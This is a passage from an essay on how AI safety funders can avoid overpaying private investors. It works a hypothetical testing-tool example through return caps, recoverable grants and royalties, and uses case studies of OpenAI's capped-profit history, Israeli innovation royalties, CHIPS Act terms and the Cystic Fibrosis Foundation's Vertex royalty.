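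The strongest objection is that customers pay for what helps them, and the people most at risk from advanced AI are mostly not the customers. A company can therefore satisfy its customers without reducing the danger. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an April 2026 post that favours companies, quotes the charity founder Kat Woods as saying that for-profits "massively distort your incentives" while non-profits distort them slightly. It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, on how easy it is to rationalise each commercial decision at the time. A founder might agree to one customer's request to keep the company alive and another's to please an investor, and end up changing what the company does without ever deciding to.

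The testing tool could drift in this way. Suppose that restricting it to paying users would raise its average value from £1.34m to £2.4m. An investor with half the shares would gain £0.53m from the restriction. The funder's half would rise by the same amount, giving it a financial reason to agree, even though the regulators and small developers it wanted to help would lose the tool.

BlueDot Impact replies that researchers also have distorted incentives, such as publishing at prestigious conferences and pleasing grantmakers, and that drifting away from a bad idea is an improvement. It concedes that many start-ups with a strong safety mission will drift into making AI more capable, and that when research groups fail, the damage is mostly wasted time. These concessions help the other side, because a safety company that turns into an AI developer may add to the risk its funder was trying to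 reduce, which is worse than a non-profit wasting its grant on the wrong problem.

The two sides disagree more about the default than about particular projects. Manifund suggests that founders ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. It thinks research for publication, public advocacy and watchdogs over AI companies fit better in non-profits. Manifund's questions are close to asking how large the funding gap is. A grant suits work that nobody will pay for, since shares in it would be worthless, while work that customers will pay for in full needs no charitable money.

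The testing tool falls between the two, as do many tools that start as free research and later find customers. Apollo Research and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, both began as non-profits and later set up companies to grow, according to Manifund. A funder that had paid for such work with an ordinary grant would have no claim on the new company. The funder could instead ask, in the original grant agreement, for shares in any company that later sells the work.

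## Caps on investors' returns

When a funder gives an investor cheap shares, it can also limit what the investor may receive from them. A return cap is usually a multiple of the sum invested. The investor takes its normal share of the company's value until it reaches the cap, and the charity or government that provided the subsidy takes any excess:

investor's payout = the smaller of (share × company's value) and (multiple × sum invested).

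Most of the overpayment in the running example comes from the one outcome in fifty where the tool earns £40m. A cap can recover money from that outcome without affecting investors' returns in the others.

### A cap for the testing tool

In the deal with cheap shares, the investor got half the tool company for £0.5m, and the funder overpaid by £0.17m on average. Under a cap, the investor still gets nothing if the tool fails and £1.5m if it earns £3m. If the tool earns £40m, the investor gets the cap, C, instead of £20m. It breaks even when

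0.18 × £1.5m + 0.02 × C = £0.5m,

which makes C £11.5m, or 23 times what the investor paid. In the best outcome the other £8.5m goes to the funder. A 2% chance of £8.5m is worth £0.17m, so the funder's net cost falls from £0.83m to £0.66m, the size of the funding gap.

| Cap | Multiple of investment | Investor's average gain | Funder's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50m | 100 | £0.17m | £0.83m |
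| £15m | 30 | £0.07m | £0.73m |
| £11.5m | 23 | £0 | £0.66m |
| £5m | 10 | −£0.13m | Investor refuses |

The cap of 100 times never binds, because half of the best outcome is only £20m, or 40 times the investment.

A return of 23 times the investment is less generous than it sounds, because this investor loses everything four times out of five. The less likely a venture is to succeed, the higher the cap has to be. If a venture had a 1% chance of success and would otherwise be worthless, an investor would need a return of 100 times the investment to break even on average.

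Breaking even also leaves the investor no reward for taking the risk. To receive £0.60m on average for its £0.5m, it would need a cap of £16.5m, or 33 times its investment.

The funder still has to guess the chance of a large success, but a cap reduces the cost of a wrong guess. If the chance of the £40m outcome were 4%, the investor would gain £0.57m on average without a cap and £0.23m with the 23-fold cap. If the chance were 1%, the investor would lose money on average even without a cap.

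These figures are present values, but a contract would probably state the cap as the cash paid out. If the investor discounts future money at 10% a year and waits ten years for a sale, £11.5m today is worth about £30m then, so the contract would have to allow a payout of 60 times the investment. A cap that rises each year can account for the wait.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

OpenAI, which ran the best-known experiment with return caps, began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shares to sell. Its backers pledged $1bn, but OpenAI says only about $130m arrived, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives*.

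In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30m over three years. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a wider partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership. The money was general support for OpenAI, which mostly worked on making AI more capable.

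Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. A funder with such ties would do well to have someone without them negotiate, though the ties don't show that Open Philanthropy got poor terms.

Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI in 2017 did not overpay any private owner, because OpenAI had none. But the published terms gave Open Philanthropy no claim on any company OpenAI might later create, and OpenAI created one in 2019. That company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $30m invested on the same terms could have returned up to $3 billion.

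### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise the money while still serving its mission (OpenAI, 2019). It created a company, OpenAI LP, which the non-profit controlled. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and the non-profit owned everything above it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, later said that staying a non-profit would have been preferable, in a sense, but that data centres cost too much. He said in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that OpenAI would become a non-profit again once it had paid investors and employees what it owed them.

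OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. A presenter of the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Profit or Purpose* laughs as she says such an investor could get "at most" that much.

OpenAI called the 100x cap "commensurate with the risks". That is true if investors thought they had about a 1% chance of making 100 times their money and would otherwise lose it all. If they thought the chance was 5%, they paid a fifth of what they thought their stake was worth.

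The structure also limited who could decide on payouts. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to The Economist's *Smart money*, investors held "profit-participation units" instead of ordinary shares, which gave them a claim on future profits but no ownership rights.

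OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. Microsoft invested after the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. In 2021 the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a blog post that collects statements from OpenAI and the press. The post describes OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps with its investors, rather than as a "capped-profit company".

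OpenAI's lower caps on later investors' returns may have mattered more to the non-profit than its 100-times cap on early investors. An investor who put in $10 million under a 100-times cap could take $1 billion before the non-profit received the excess, while one who put in $10 billion under a 9-times cap could take $90 billion. In early 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more, and Fortune reported that Microsoft could receive most of OpenAI's profits for years.

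In 2023 The Economist also reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. According to the blog post, OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. A cap of 100 times that grew at this rate would double about every four years and pass 600 times after ten. Some increase is reasonable if investors have to wait longer than they expected. But an investment that grew by less than 20% a year after 2025 would have moved further from the cap each year, even if its return was good.

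### How the caps ended

The caps became harder to keep as OpenAI needed more money. During OpenAI's 2024 fundraising, some investors hoped that Microsoft would give up part of its claim on future profits, because that claim lowered the value of their own shares. Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that Microsoft could veto any change to its claim and had not wanted to alter it in that round.

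Investors made a $6.6 billion funding round conditional on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years, according to a Reuters report cited in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), a study of unusual company structures at OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit would have lost control of the company and received shares in it. Critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, to block the plan.

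In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. It still intended to replace the profit-sharing units with ordinary shares, as Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in *What OpenAI’s Governance Reversal Means*.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the non-profit's new 26% stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the price passes a set level. OpenAI says that the warrant runs for 15 years, and that the Foundation will receive more shares the further the price is above that level when the warrant expires. The warrant gives the Foundation some of what a cap would have given it, since it pays out only if the company does very well.

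Both attorneys general let the deal proceed on conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced a formal statement of no objection after a review of more than a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) lists the main terms:

- The non-profit can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- Its safety committee can review the company's work and stop the release of a product.
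- Within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors must not also sit on the company's board.

The California Attorney General (2025) also obtained a signed agreement, which includes a promise to keep both headquarters in the state. These terms mostly protect the non-profit's control. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that even this control was illusory, because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the company.

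At the $1.25 trillion valuation that Nairametrics reported for OpenAI's 2026 private fundraising, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, before allowing for dilution by newer investors.

### Did the non-profit give up too much?

Zvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the deal moved an enormous sum from the non-profit to investors. He writes that the non-profit had held most of the rights to future profit in a company worth well over $500 billion and ended up with 26%.

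Whether he is right depends on how much investors and employees could have received before reaching their caps. Suppose that the caps added up to $300 billion, an invented figure, and that the non-profit would have received everything above that and nothing below it. The table leaves out the warrant.

| OpenAI's eventual value | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
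|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $0 | $52bn |
| $405bn | $105bn | $105bn |
| $500bn | $200bn | $130bn |
| $1,250bn | $950bn | $325bn |

On these figures, the non-profit does better with shares if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $405 billion, and much worse if it ends up worth more. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the calculation with the real total. Weiss quotes critics who complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its caps.

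If the reported 20% annual increase applied to every cap, $300 billion would have grown to about $750 billion within five years. In that case, the non-profit had less to lose by October 2025 than Zvi's comparison implies, because it would already have lost a good deal through the earlier rule change, which drew far less attention.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that it could not have raised the money any other way. Donors had supplied $130m, and investors were offering billions on condition that OpenAI remove the caps. A quarter of a well-funded company may be worth more than nearly all the distant profits of one that has run out of money. Taylor adds that the Foundation now has a direct path to major resources before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people). Under the caps, it might have waited many years while other claimants were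 paid first.

This reply works better for new investors than for earlier ones. OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the existing caps, since the earlier investors had already invested on those terms. But it needed the earlier investors' consent. Microsoft had a veto and was also giving up a claim that might have brought it most of the profits for years. So the exchange was not simply a gift to investors, but its terms were probably more generous than raising new money required.

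The Delaware review considered the price. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's summary, *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, says the attorney general examined whether the deal treated the non-profit fairly. OpenAI says the board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said questions remained about how fair the deal was.

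A smaller funder would face the same problem. When it invests in the testing tool, the right to returns above the 23-fold cap is worth £0.17m on average. Once it is clear that the tool will earn £40m, that right is worth £8.5m. Investors have little reason to ask for the cap's removal until they expect to reach it, which is when removing it costs the funder most. A funder that agrees to remove a cap should therefore ask for compensation based on the company's prospects at that time.

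### When caps change what investors want

A cap can return money to the funder and may make investors less eager to put profit before safety. Weiss is mainly concerned with the second purpose and doubts that caps achieve it reliably, because many investors in AI companies have aims other than the return on their shares. Deals involving corporate investors provided 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023 up to mid-October. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. A cap on Microsoft's profits from OpenAI, for example, would not have made the company less keen to put OpenAI's models in its own products.

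Investors can also earn money outside the cap through other business with the company. Suppose the investor in the testing tool owns a cloud business and charges the tool company £1.0m for computing that costs £0.5m to provide. It makes a £0.5m profit, equal to its whole investment, without receiving anything on its shares. To prevent this, the cap would have to count profits from such contracts. Microsoft has had a claim on OpenAI's revenue separate from its stake. In May 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the two companies had agreed to limit these payments to $38 billion in total, but Reuters could not verify the figure.

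A cap can lead investors to veto a safety measure that would raise the company's average value, even when they care only about their shares. Weiss imagines a start-up worth $100m on average, with two owners who each hold half and can each veto safety decisions. The managers want to add a safety feature that has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120m, for instance by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90m because of its cost. The company gains $5m on average, so an uncapped owner gains $2.5m and agrees, but a capped owner may refuse.

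| Cap on the owner's payout | Payout if the company is worth $90m | Payout if it is worth $120m | Change in average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $5m | $5m | $0 |
| $50m | $45m | $50m | −$2.5m |
| $500m | $45m | $60m | +$2.5m |

With the $50m cap, the owner bears the loss if the feature fails and gains nothing if it works. With the $5m cap, the owner has no financial stake in the decision, so even a slight concern for the public would be enough for the owner to agree. The $500m cap has no effect.

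The example depends on the capped owner having a veto. A funder can avoid the problem by giving capped investors no say over safety, as OpenAI partly did with its voting rule for directors. Weiss also accepts that a cap helps when profit and the public interest conflict, provided it is low enough to affect the investor.

The earlier example of the testing tool shows how narrow that help can be. Restricting the tool to paying users raised its average value from £1.34m to £2.4m and gave an investor with half the shares a further £0.53m. If the extra money came entirely from making the £40m outcome larger, the 23-fold cap would take all of the investor's gain, leaving it no reason to restrict the tool. If it came from raising the £3m outcome to £8.9m, the investor's half would be worth £4.4m, well below the cap, and the investor would keep the full £0.53m. For most tools, the prospect of modest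 commercial success is the more likely reason to restrict access, and a cap high enough to attract an investor does not remove it.

Weiss concludes that structures like OpenAI's are fragile. Formal control matters less than it appears when a company depends on someone else for money, computing or staff. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but had to take him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board that can't replace its investors will find it hard to refuse their requests to lift a cap. Weiss expects caps to work best where investors want mainly financial returns, do no other business with the company and have a realistic chance of reaching the limit.

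Some of Weiss's objections matter less to a funder whose only aim is to avoid overpaying. If the tool earns £40m and the contract holds, the funder gets its £8.5m even if the cap never changed the investor's behaviour.

### Raising more money and selling the company

Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and depend on a few large successes to make up for the losses. A cap limits what they earn from those successes. Twenty investments like the one in the testing tool would cost £10m and return £13.4m on average without caps. Caps of 23 times the investment would reduce the average return to £10m, and caps of 10 times would reduce it to £7.4m. Employees who hold shares make a similar calculation, so a capped company may have to pay higher salaries. Weiss thinks founders with exceptional reputations can persuade investors to accept such terms, as OpenAI's did in 2019, but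 most start-ups can't.

A company could cap its first investors' returns and sell ordinary shares to later investors. The later investors lose nothing if the returns above the cap go to a charity outside the company. But if the company keeps that money for research, they gain, and part of what the funder meant to recover goes to them.

Caps also affect when investors want to sell. Suppose the testing tool does well and a buyer offers £23m for the company. The investor's half is £11.5m, exactly its cap. If the owners wait, the company is equally likely to end up worth £60m or £5m.

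| | Sell now for £23m | Wait (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | £11.5m | £7.0m |
| Funder | £11.5m | £25.5m |
| Total | £23.0m | £32.5m |

Waiting is worth £9.5m more in total than selling now, but it would leave the investor worse off, so the investor will press for a sale. The buyer might also end open access to the tool. The funder therefore needs a say in any sale, particularly once the investor is near its cap.

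Weiss describes deals in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft hired the staff of the AI start-ups Adept, Character.AI and Inflection and paid to license their technology, instead of buying the companies. The start-ups could use the fees to repay their investors. A cap on only dividends and share sales might miss such payments, so the cap should apply to everything an investor receives because of its stake.

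### Dividend limits and annual caps

British law limits what investors can earn from a community interest company, a legal form for businesses that serve a community. Its total dividends can't exceed 35% of the profits available for distribution. If it closes, shareholders can get back what they paid for their shares, and the rest must go to a charity or another company with the same restrictions. The company can't remove these limits at a large investor's request, so they are harder to renegotiate than OpenAI's caps.

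However, the dividend limit suits the testing tool poorly. If the tool's whole value arrived as profit, dividends would average 35% of £1.34m, or £0.47m, so an investor that paid £0.5m would lose money on average even if it owned every share. The limit withholds 65% of the profit from investors in both the £3m and £40m outcomes, while the 23-fold cap takes nothing from the smaller success. The company keeps the withheld profit, so the funder's net cost would not fall unless the company used that money to replace a later grant.

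Other schemes cap the annual rate of return. In a social impact bond, investors pay for a public service and the government repays them if the service meets agreed targets. The first, which began at Peterborough prison in 2010 to reduce reoffending, limited investors to about 13% a year. That can be enough when the service has a good chance of meeting its targets. At 13% a year for ten years, an investor in the testing tool would receive at most 3.4 times its money, far below the 23 times it needs to break even.

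## Repayment if the project makes money

A funder that gives a grant can ask for part of it back if the project makes money, even though the funder holds no shares and there is no investor whose returns it could cap. In the four cases out of five where the testing tool earns nothing, the company would keep the whole grant. In the others, it would return part of it.

### Forms of repayment

A recoverable grant is one that the company repays, wholly or partly, if the project earns money. Suppose the funder pays the full £2.0m for the testing tool and takes half of what the tool earns until it has its £2.0m back. If the tool earns £3m, the company repays £1.5m. If it earns £40m, the company repays £2.0m and then stops. On average the funder recovers

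0.18 × £1.5m + 0.02 × £2.0m = £0.31m.

The agreement usually has an end date, say ten years after the tool is finished, so that the company doesn't have to report its earnings indefinitely. If someone buys the company before then, the funder can take the balance from the sale price or require the buyer to continue the payments. A company that moves abroad still owes the money, but the funder may have to pursue it in a foreign court.

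With a loan forgiven on failure, the company owes £2.0m on a fixed date, normally with interest, unless it can show the project failed. The tool company could repay in full in both successful outcomes, so the funder would recover on average 20% of £2.0m, or £0.40m. Lenders usually demand the balance immediately if the borrower is sold or moves abroad.

The loan contract has to define failure. If failure means that the tool doesn't work, a company with an excellent free tool and no paying customers owes £2.0m it doesn't have. A safety funder should define failure by earnings instead.

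A royalty is a percentage of sales, which the company pays even in years when it makes a loss. The rate is low because sales are much larger than profits. If the £3m outcome came from sales of £10m and the £40m outcome from sales of £100m, a 3% royalty with a £2.0m ceiling would bring in £0.3m and £2.0m, or £0.09m on average. At that rate, the company would repay the grant only once the tool's sales reached £67m. The royalty can last until the company reaches the ceiling or for a set number of years. It should stay attached to the product, so that a buyer or a foreign licensee keeps paying.

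Under profit-sharing above a forecast, the funder receives a share only if the project earns more than the forecast used to set the grant. Suppose the forecast for the tool were £1.34m and the funder took half of any earnings above that, up to 75% of the grant. The funder would receive £0.83m from the £3m outcome and £1.5m from the £40m outcome, for an average of £0.18m across all possible outcomes. The agreement should count the proceeds of a sale as earnings. Otherwise the owners could avoid paying by selling the company, at home or abroad, just before it reached the forecast.

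A clawback for breach requires the company to return the grant, usually with interest, if it breaks a condition within an agreed period, regardless of what it earns. Breaches might include closing the tool to the public, moving the work abroad or selling to a buyer the funder has not approved. If the company meets the conditions, the funder recovers nothing, even if the project makes money.

A successful company may profit from breaking the grant's conditions. In the earlier example, restricting the testing tool to paying users could raise the £3m outcome to £8.9m, and the owners would willingly return £2.0m to gain the extra £5.9m. Clawing back only the grant therefore deters a breach least when the tool proves valuable.

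### Why a ceiling equal to the grant recovers so little

If each successful project stops paying once it has repaid its own funding, the funder won't recover what it spent on the projects that fail, which repay nothing.

| Repayment terms for a £2.0m grant | Tool earns £3m | Tool earns £40m | Average recovered | Funder's net cost | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of earnings until £2m is repaid | £1.5m | £2m | £0.31m | £1.69m | £1.03m |
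| All earnings until £2m is repaid | £2m | £2m | £0.40m | £1.60m | £0.94m |
| Half of earnings until £6m is repaid | £1.5m | £6m | £0.39m | £1.61m | £0.95m |
| Half of earnings without limit | £1.5m | £20m | £0.67m | £1.33m | £0.67m |

The tool has only a 20% chance of earning anything, so with a £2m ceiling the funder can recover at most £0.40m on average, even if it takes all of the tool's first earnings. The £40m outcome accounts for most of the tool's average value, but only £0.04m of the funder's average recovery. Raising the ceiling to three times the grant helps only a little, since the company would still keep £34m of the £40m.

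An uncapped right to half of earnings is worth the same as half the shares. The owners are still £0.67m better off, because the funder paid the whole cost and took only half the value. As with shares, the funder could avoid this by paying only £1.33m and leaving the company to cover the rest.

These sums assume the ceiling rises with interest. If it does not, the company's £2.0m repayment after ten years is worth only £0.77m today at a 10% discount rate.

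### Israel's royalties on research grants

Israel has made repayable research grants to companies for decades, now through a state agency, the Israel Innovation Authority. Under the main terms it sets out for investors in *Royalties Intellectual Property*, a company pays 3% to 5% of its annual revenue from the funded project until it has repaid the grant plus interest. If the project never earns revenue, the company pays no royalties. According to Mondaq's *The Israel Innovation Authority Issues New Directives Regarding Royalty Payments*, the authority cut the rate for companies with turnover below $70m from 3.5% to 3% in 2017 and left it at 5% for larger ones.

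The Israel Innovation Authority charges low interest for such risky money. Under its royalty procedure, *נוהל 200-03 דיווח ותשלום תמלוגים* (2024), it links each grant to the dollar. Since January 2024, companies with income of up to $70m and grants approved between July 2017 and the end of 2023 have paid interest of about 0.7 percentage points above SOFR, an American benchmark rate for overnight loans. That roughly makes up for the delay in repayment, but not for grants that companies never repay.

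The terms become much tougher when a company sells the funded technology abroad. The authority must approve the sale, and it calculates its payment from the grant, the sale price and the company's research spending, less royalties already paid. The minimum payment is the grant plus interest, less those royalties. The maximum is six times the grant plus interest, or three times if the buyer promises to keep the company's research jobs in Israel for at least three years.

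If the testing tool had a £2.0m grant on Israeli terms, these ceilings would limit the state's recovery from the £40m outcome as follows, excluding interest.

| What happens to the successful tool | Most the state could receive | Worth on average, at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays and pays royalties | £2m | £0.04m |
| Foreign buyer keeps the research jobs in Israel | £6m | £0.12m |
| Foreign buyer moves the research jobs | £12m | £0.24m |

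In Israel, a sale abroad can bring in six times as much as ordinary royalties from the same success. Israel designed the higher payments to keep jobs and know-how in the country, and a company that stays and prospers never pays more than its grant plus interest. A safety funder has less reason to care where the engineers live, so it could ask for the same multiple on any large sale.

The authority reports that the median start-up that sold funded know-how abroad between 2005 and 2024 repaid less than 1.5 times its grant. That figure doesn't show how much of its money the state recovered overall, because it leaves out companies that never made such a sale, and a median doesn't reflect the size of the few very large payments that matter most.

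Moving production abroad also normally raises a company's royalty ceiling and speeds up its payments, according to *Revisions to the Israeli Innovation Authority Rules*, a guide by the law firm Goldfarb. Companies need approval first, except for moves of less than 10% of manufacturing capacity, which they only have to report.

*The Encouragement of Research, Development and Technological Innovation in the Industry Law* (English version, Israel Innovation Authority, 2025) closes several ways of avoiding payment. Royalties cover income from services that go with the product, and income received by a parent company, a subsidiary or a business licensed to make the product. A recipient with other business must keep separate accounts for the funded project. The state can collect unpaid royalties the same way it collects taxes.

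Under the same law, a company that obtained its grant by making false statements must repay it with interest within 60 days. A company that breaks other conditions may have to repay within 90 days. Unless the authority's research committee waives the debt, a company that goes into liquidation before finishing the project must also repay the grant, although there may be little left to collect.

Parts of this law would suit an open safety tool badly, because Israel wants to keep the benefits of research at home and a safety funder usually wants them to spread. Where the authority has set ownership rules for a grant, the company needs permission to disclose the funded know-how to anyone else, inside or outside Israel. Disclosing it without permission carries a penalty of three years in prison. The developers of the testing tool would therefore need permission to share their know-how, which is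 what a safety funder would be paying them to do.

The law generally bars the authority from buying shares, which helps explain why it relies on royalties, but it can join investment partnerships. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Innovation Authority Activity in 2025* says that 2025 was the last year of the authority's R&D Fund, though other programmes continue. It also reports that cybersecurity received less than 1% of the authority's early-stage money, compared with 28% of private early-stage investment. Awarding grants where private money is scarce probably prevents more overpayment than a 3% royalty can recover.

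### Profit-sharing under the US CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises semiconductor factories in the United States. NIST's *Notice of Funding Opportunity CHIPS Incentives Program Commercial Fabrication Facilities* set the Commerce Department's terms for commercial factories and offered up to $38.22 billion in direct funding. The department expected most direct awards to cover 5% to 15% of a project's capital costs, on top of a tax credit. It told applicants not to use the money to replace private capital or to earn outsized returns.

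Each applicant had to forecast the factory's cash flows over its lifetime. Officials compared the forecast with market data and similar projects, and used it to help set the award. A company receiving more than $150m in direct funding had to share part of any cash flow above an agreed threshold, which was higher than the forecast. Under the notice, the percentage would be set in each contract, and the payments would not exceed 75% of the award. The department could waive profit-sharing in exceptional cases.

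This arrangement gives a company less reason to understate its prospects, because a low forecast brings a larger grant but also makes profit-sharing start sooner. The cap on repayments weakens this effect. In the earlier example, a company that claimed the testing tool was worth £0.5m received a £1.5m grant, £0.84m more than it needed. If it had to repay half of its earnings above £0.5m, up to a total of 75% of the grant, it would pay about £1.1m in either successful outcome. Averaged over all outcomes, including failure, the repayment would be £0.23m, so the company would still gain about £0.6m from the false forecast.

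The notice also allows the department to ask a parent company to guarantee any clawback if the project is in a subsidiary with few assets. Without that guarantee, a developer that set up a new company for the testing tool could let it go bankrupt and owe nothing.

### Intel's grants become shares

In August 2025 the US government converted much of its support for the chipmaker Intel into part ownership of the company. Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. The money came from existing support for Intel, with $5.7 billion from CHIPS grants that it had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a defence programme called Secure Enclave.

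Intel had already received another $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants. The deal cancelled the profit-sharing and clawback terms on that money, and the government received no additional shares for it. Intel pointed out that the government was buying below the market price, but if the $2.2 billion counts as part of the cost, the government paid about $25.60 a share.

The exchange was probably a good way for taxpayers to recover money. Under the notice's 75% limit, profit-sharing on the $2.2 billion could have returned at most $1.65 billion, and only if Intel's factories beat their forecasts. The shares have some value as long as Intel does, and each $10 rise in their price adds about $4.3 billion to the value of the government's stake.

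The government gave up more control than money. It has no seat on the board and must vote with the directors on most matters. Channel News' *CHIPS Act Requirements for Intel Waived* reports that the changes removed most of the earlier restrictions, including some workforce requirements. Intel still can't spend CHIPS money on dividends or share buybacks, or sell control to certain prohibited groups. A safety funder that made a similar exchange could own a valuable stake in the testing tool but have no way to keep the tool open.

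The department has since kept both options. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025) warned applicants for research money that officials might expect a part of any gains, for example through shares. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says that a more recent notice, with concept plans due by 1 November 2026, lets officials choose the form of each award, which can still be direct funding without shares.

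### Canada's repayable contributions

Canada's federal government often supports technology companies with repayable contributions. Some are conditional, and the company repays them through a royalty on its revenue. Technology Partnerships Canada, which ran from 1996 to 2006, mostly used conditional contributions, and critics complained that it recovered too little of its money. Others are unconditional, so the company repays a fixed sum in instalments even if the project fails. Regional development agencies use unconditional contributions widely and usually charge no interest.

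An interest-free loan can contain a large subsidy. If a company borrowed £2.0m for the testing tool and repaid it in five equal yearly instalments starting in year six, the repayments would be worth £0.94m today at a discount rate of 10%. The remaining £1.06m would be a subsidy, £0.40m more than the gap.

That calculation works for a large company that is certain to repay. A start-up with no other product would be unable to repay in four cases out of five, so the funder would lose most of its money whatever the contract said. A cautious founder might also refuse to take on the debt. Unconditional repayment therefore suits large developers better than the small teams that most need the money.

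### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Vertex

The best-known charitable royalty shows how much a funder can recover when repayment is not capped at the sum it paid. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American patients' charity, put about $150m into drug research at a company that later became part of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, and then at Vertex itself, in return for a royalty on sales of any resulting drugs. Regulators approved the first, Kalydeco, in 2012. In 2014 the foundation sold its royalty rights to Royalty Pharma, an investment company, for $3.3 billion, about 22 times what it had spent. It sold a remaining interest in 2020 for $575m, plus up to $75m later.

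If the foundation had agreed to a ceiling equal to its funding, it would have received about $150m, and Vertex's shareholders would have kept the rest. Few medical charities have had a comparable success, so the case is weak evidence of the average return on such royalties. It does show how much a funder can give up by accepting a ceiling when a project succeeds on this scale.

The royalty also drew criticism. Kalydeco cost about $294,000 a year when it went on sale, and a group of doctors and researchers protested to Vertex about the price. Critics said a charity for patients had a conflict of interest if it earned more when their medicine cost more. The foundation replied that it did not set the price, that companies would not have worked on such a rare disease without the prospect of profit, and that it would spend the proceeds on research and care, including for patients whom Kalydeco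 could not help.

The foundation's reply is a good defence of how it used the money, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A charity that shares in sales has less reason to campaign for lower prices, even if it never intends to hold back. Selling the royalty ended the foundation's direct interest in future sales, though the price depended on how large buyers expected those sales to be.

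An AI safety funder with a royalty on the testing tool would have the same problem. The tool is free, so the royalty would come from advice and the hosted version. The funder would earn more if the free version were awkward to use and regulators had to pay for help. It could reduce this conflict of interest by agreeing in advance to sell the royalty, or by letting staff who don't manage the royalty decide whether the company has kept the tool open.

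### Is the money worth collecting?

Among the AI safety programmes described so far, only ARIA's has a term of this kind, a small royalty on commercial use by businesses outside the UK. The Alignment Project can ask for a refund for unfinished work, but recipients own their results and can profit from them. Many safety grants go to universities and non-profits with nothing to sell, and the grants are often too small for repayment to be worthwhile. The terms that recover £0.31m from a £2.0m grant would recover £70,000 on average from a £450,000 grant.

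Someone has to write the agreement, check the accounts and chase late payments. If this work cost £0.1m per project, it would use up a third of the £0.31m, and the £450,000 grant would lose money. The CHIPS programme avoids this by requiring profit-sharing only on awards above $150m. A threshold is sensible in principle, but that one is far too high for safety research.

Companies can also hide earnings. If the testing tool earned £3m and the company paid its parent a £1m "management fee", a funder entitled to half the profit would get £1.0m instead of £1.5m. Its average recovery would fall from £0.31m to £0.22m. A royalty on sales avoids disputes over costs, but a company can still sell the tool in a package with other software and claim that customers paid only for the rest. Israel's rules on affiliates and separate accounts help but add paperwork.

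Losing good applicants could cost the funder more than any of this. A company offered £2.0m for the testing tool would gain at least £0.67m on average under any of the terms in the table of ceilings, but it may still refuse if it worries that a royalty will put off its next investor or a future buyer. If the funder values the tool at £10m and nobody else would build it, recovering £0.31m is worthwhile only if the terms raise the chance of a refusal by less than about 4 percentage points. For terms that recover £0.67m, the limit is about 8 points.

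A funder could avoid the monitoring by cutting the grant by £0.31m instead. This would save the same amount on average, but the company would have to find the money at the start, even though the tool earns nothing in four cases out of five. Repayment suits small companies better because they pay only after the tool has earned something.

A simpler term would give the funder half of any earnings above £5m. It would recover nothing from the £3m outcome and £17.5m from the £40m outcome, or £0.35m on average. That is slightly more than the ordinary recoverable grant brings in, and the funder would have little to audit unless the company became obviously successful. The agreement would have to count dividends and licence fees as well as sale proceeds, or owners who never sold the company would pay nothing.

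## Paying for results

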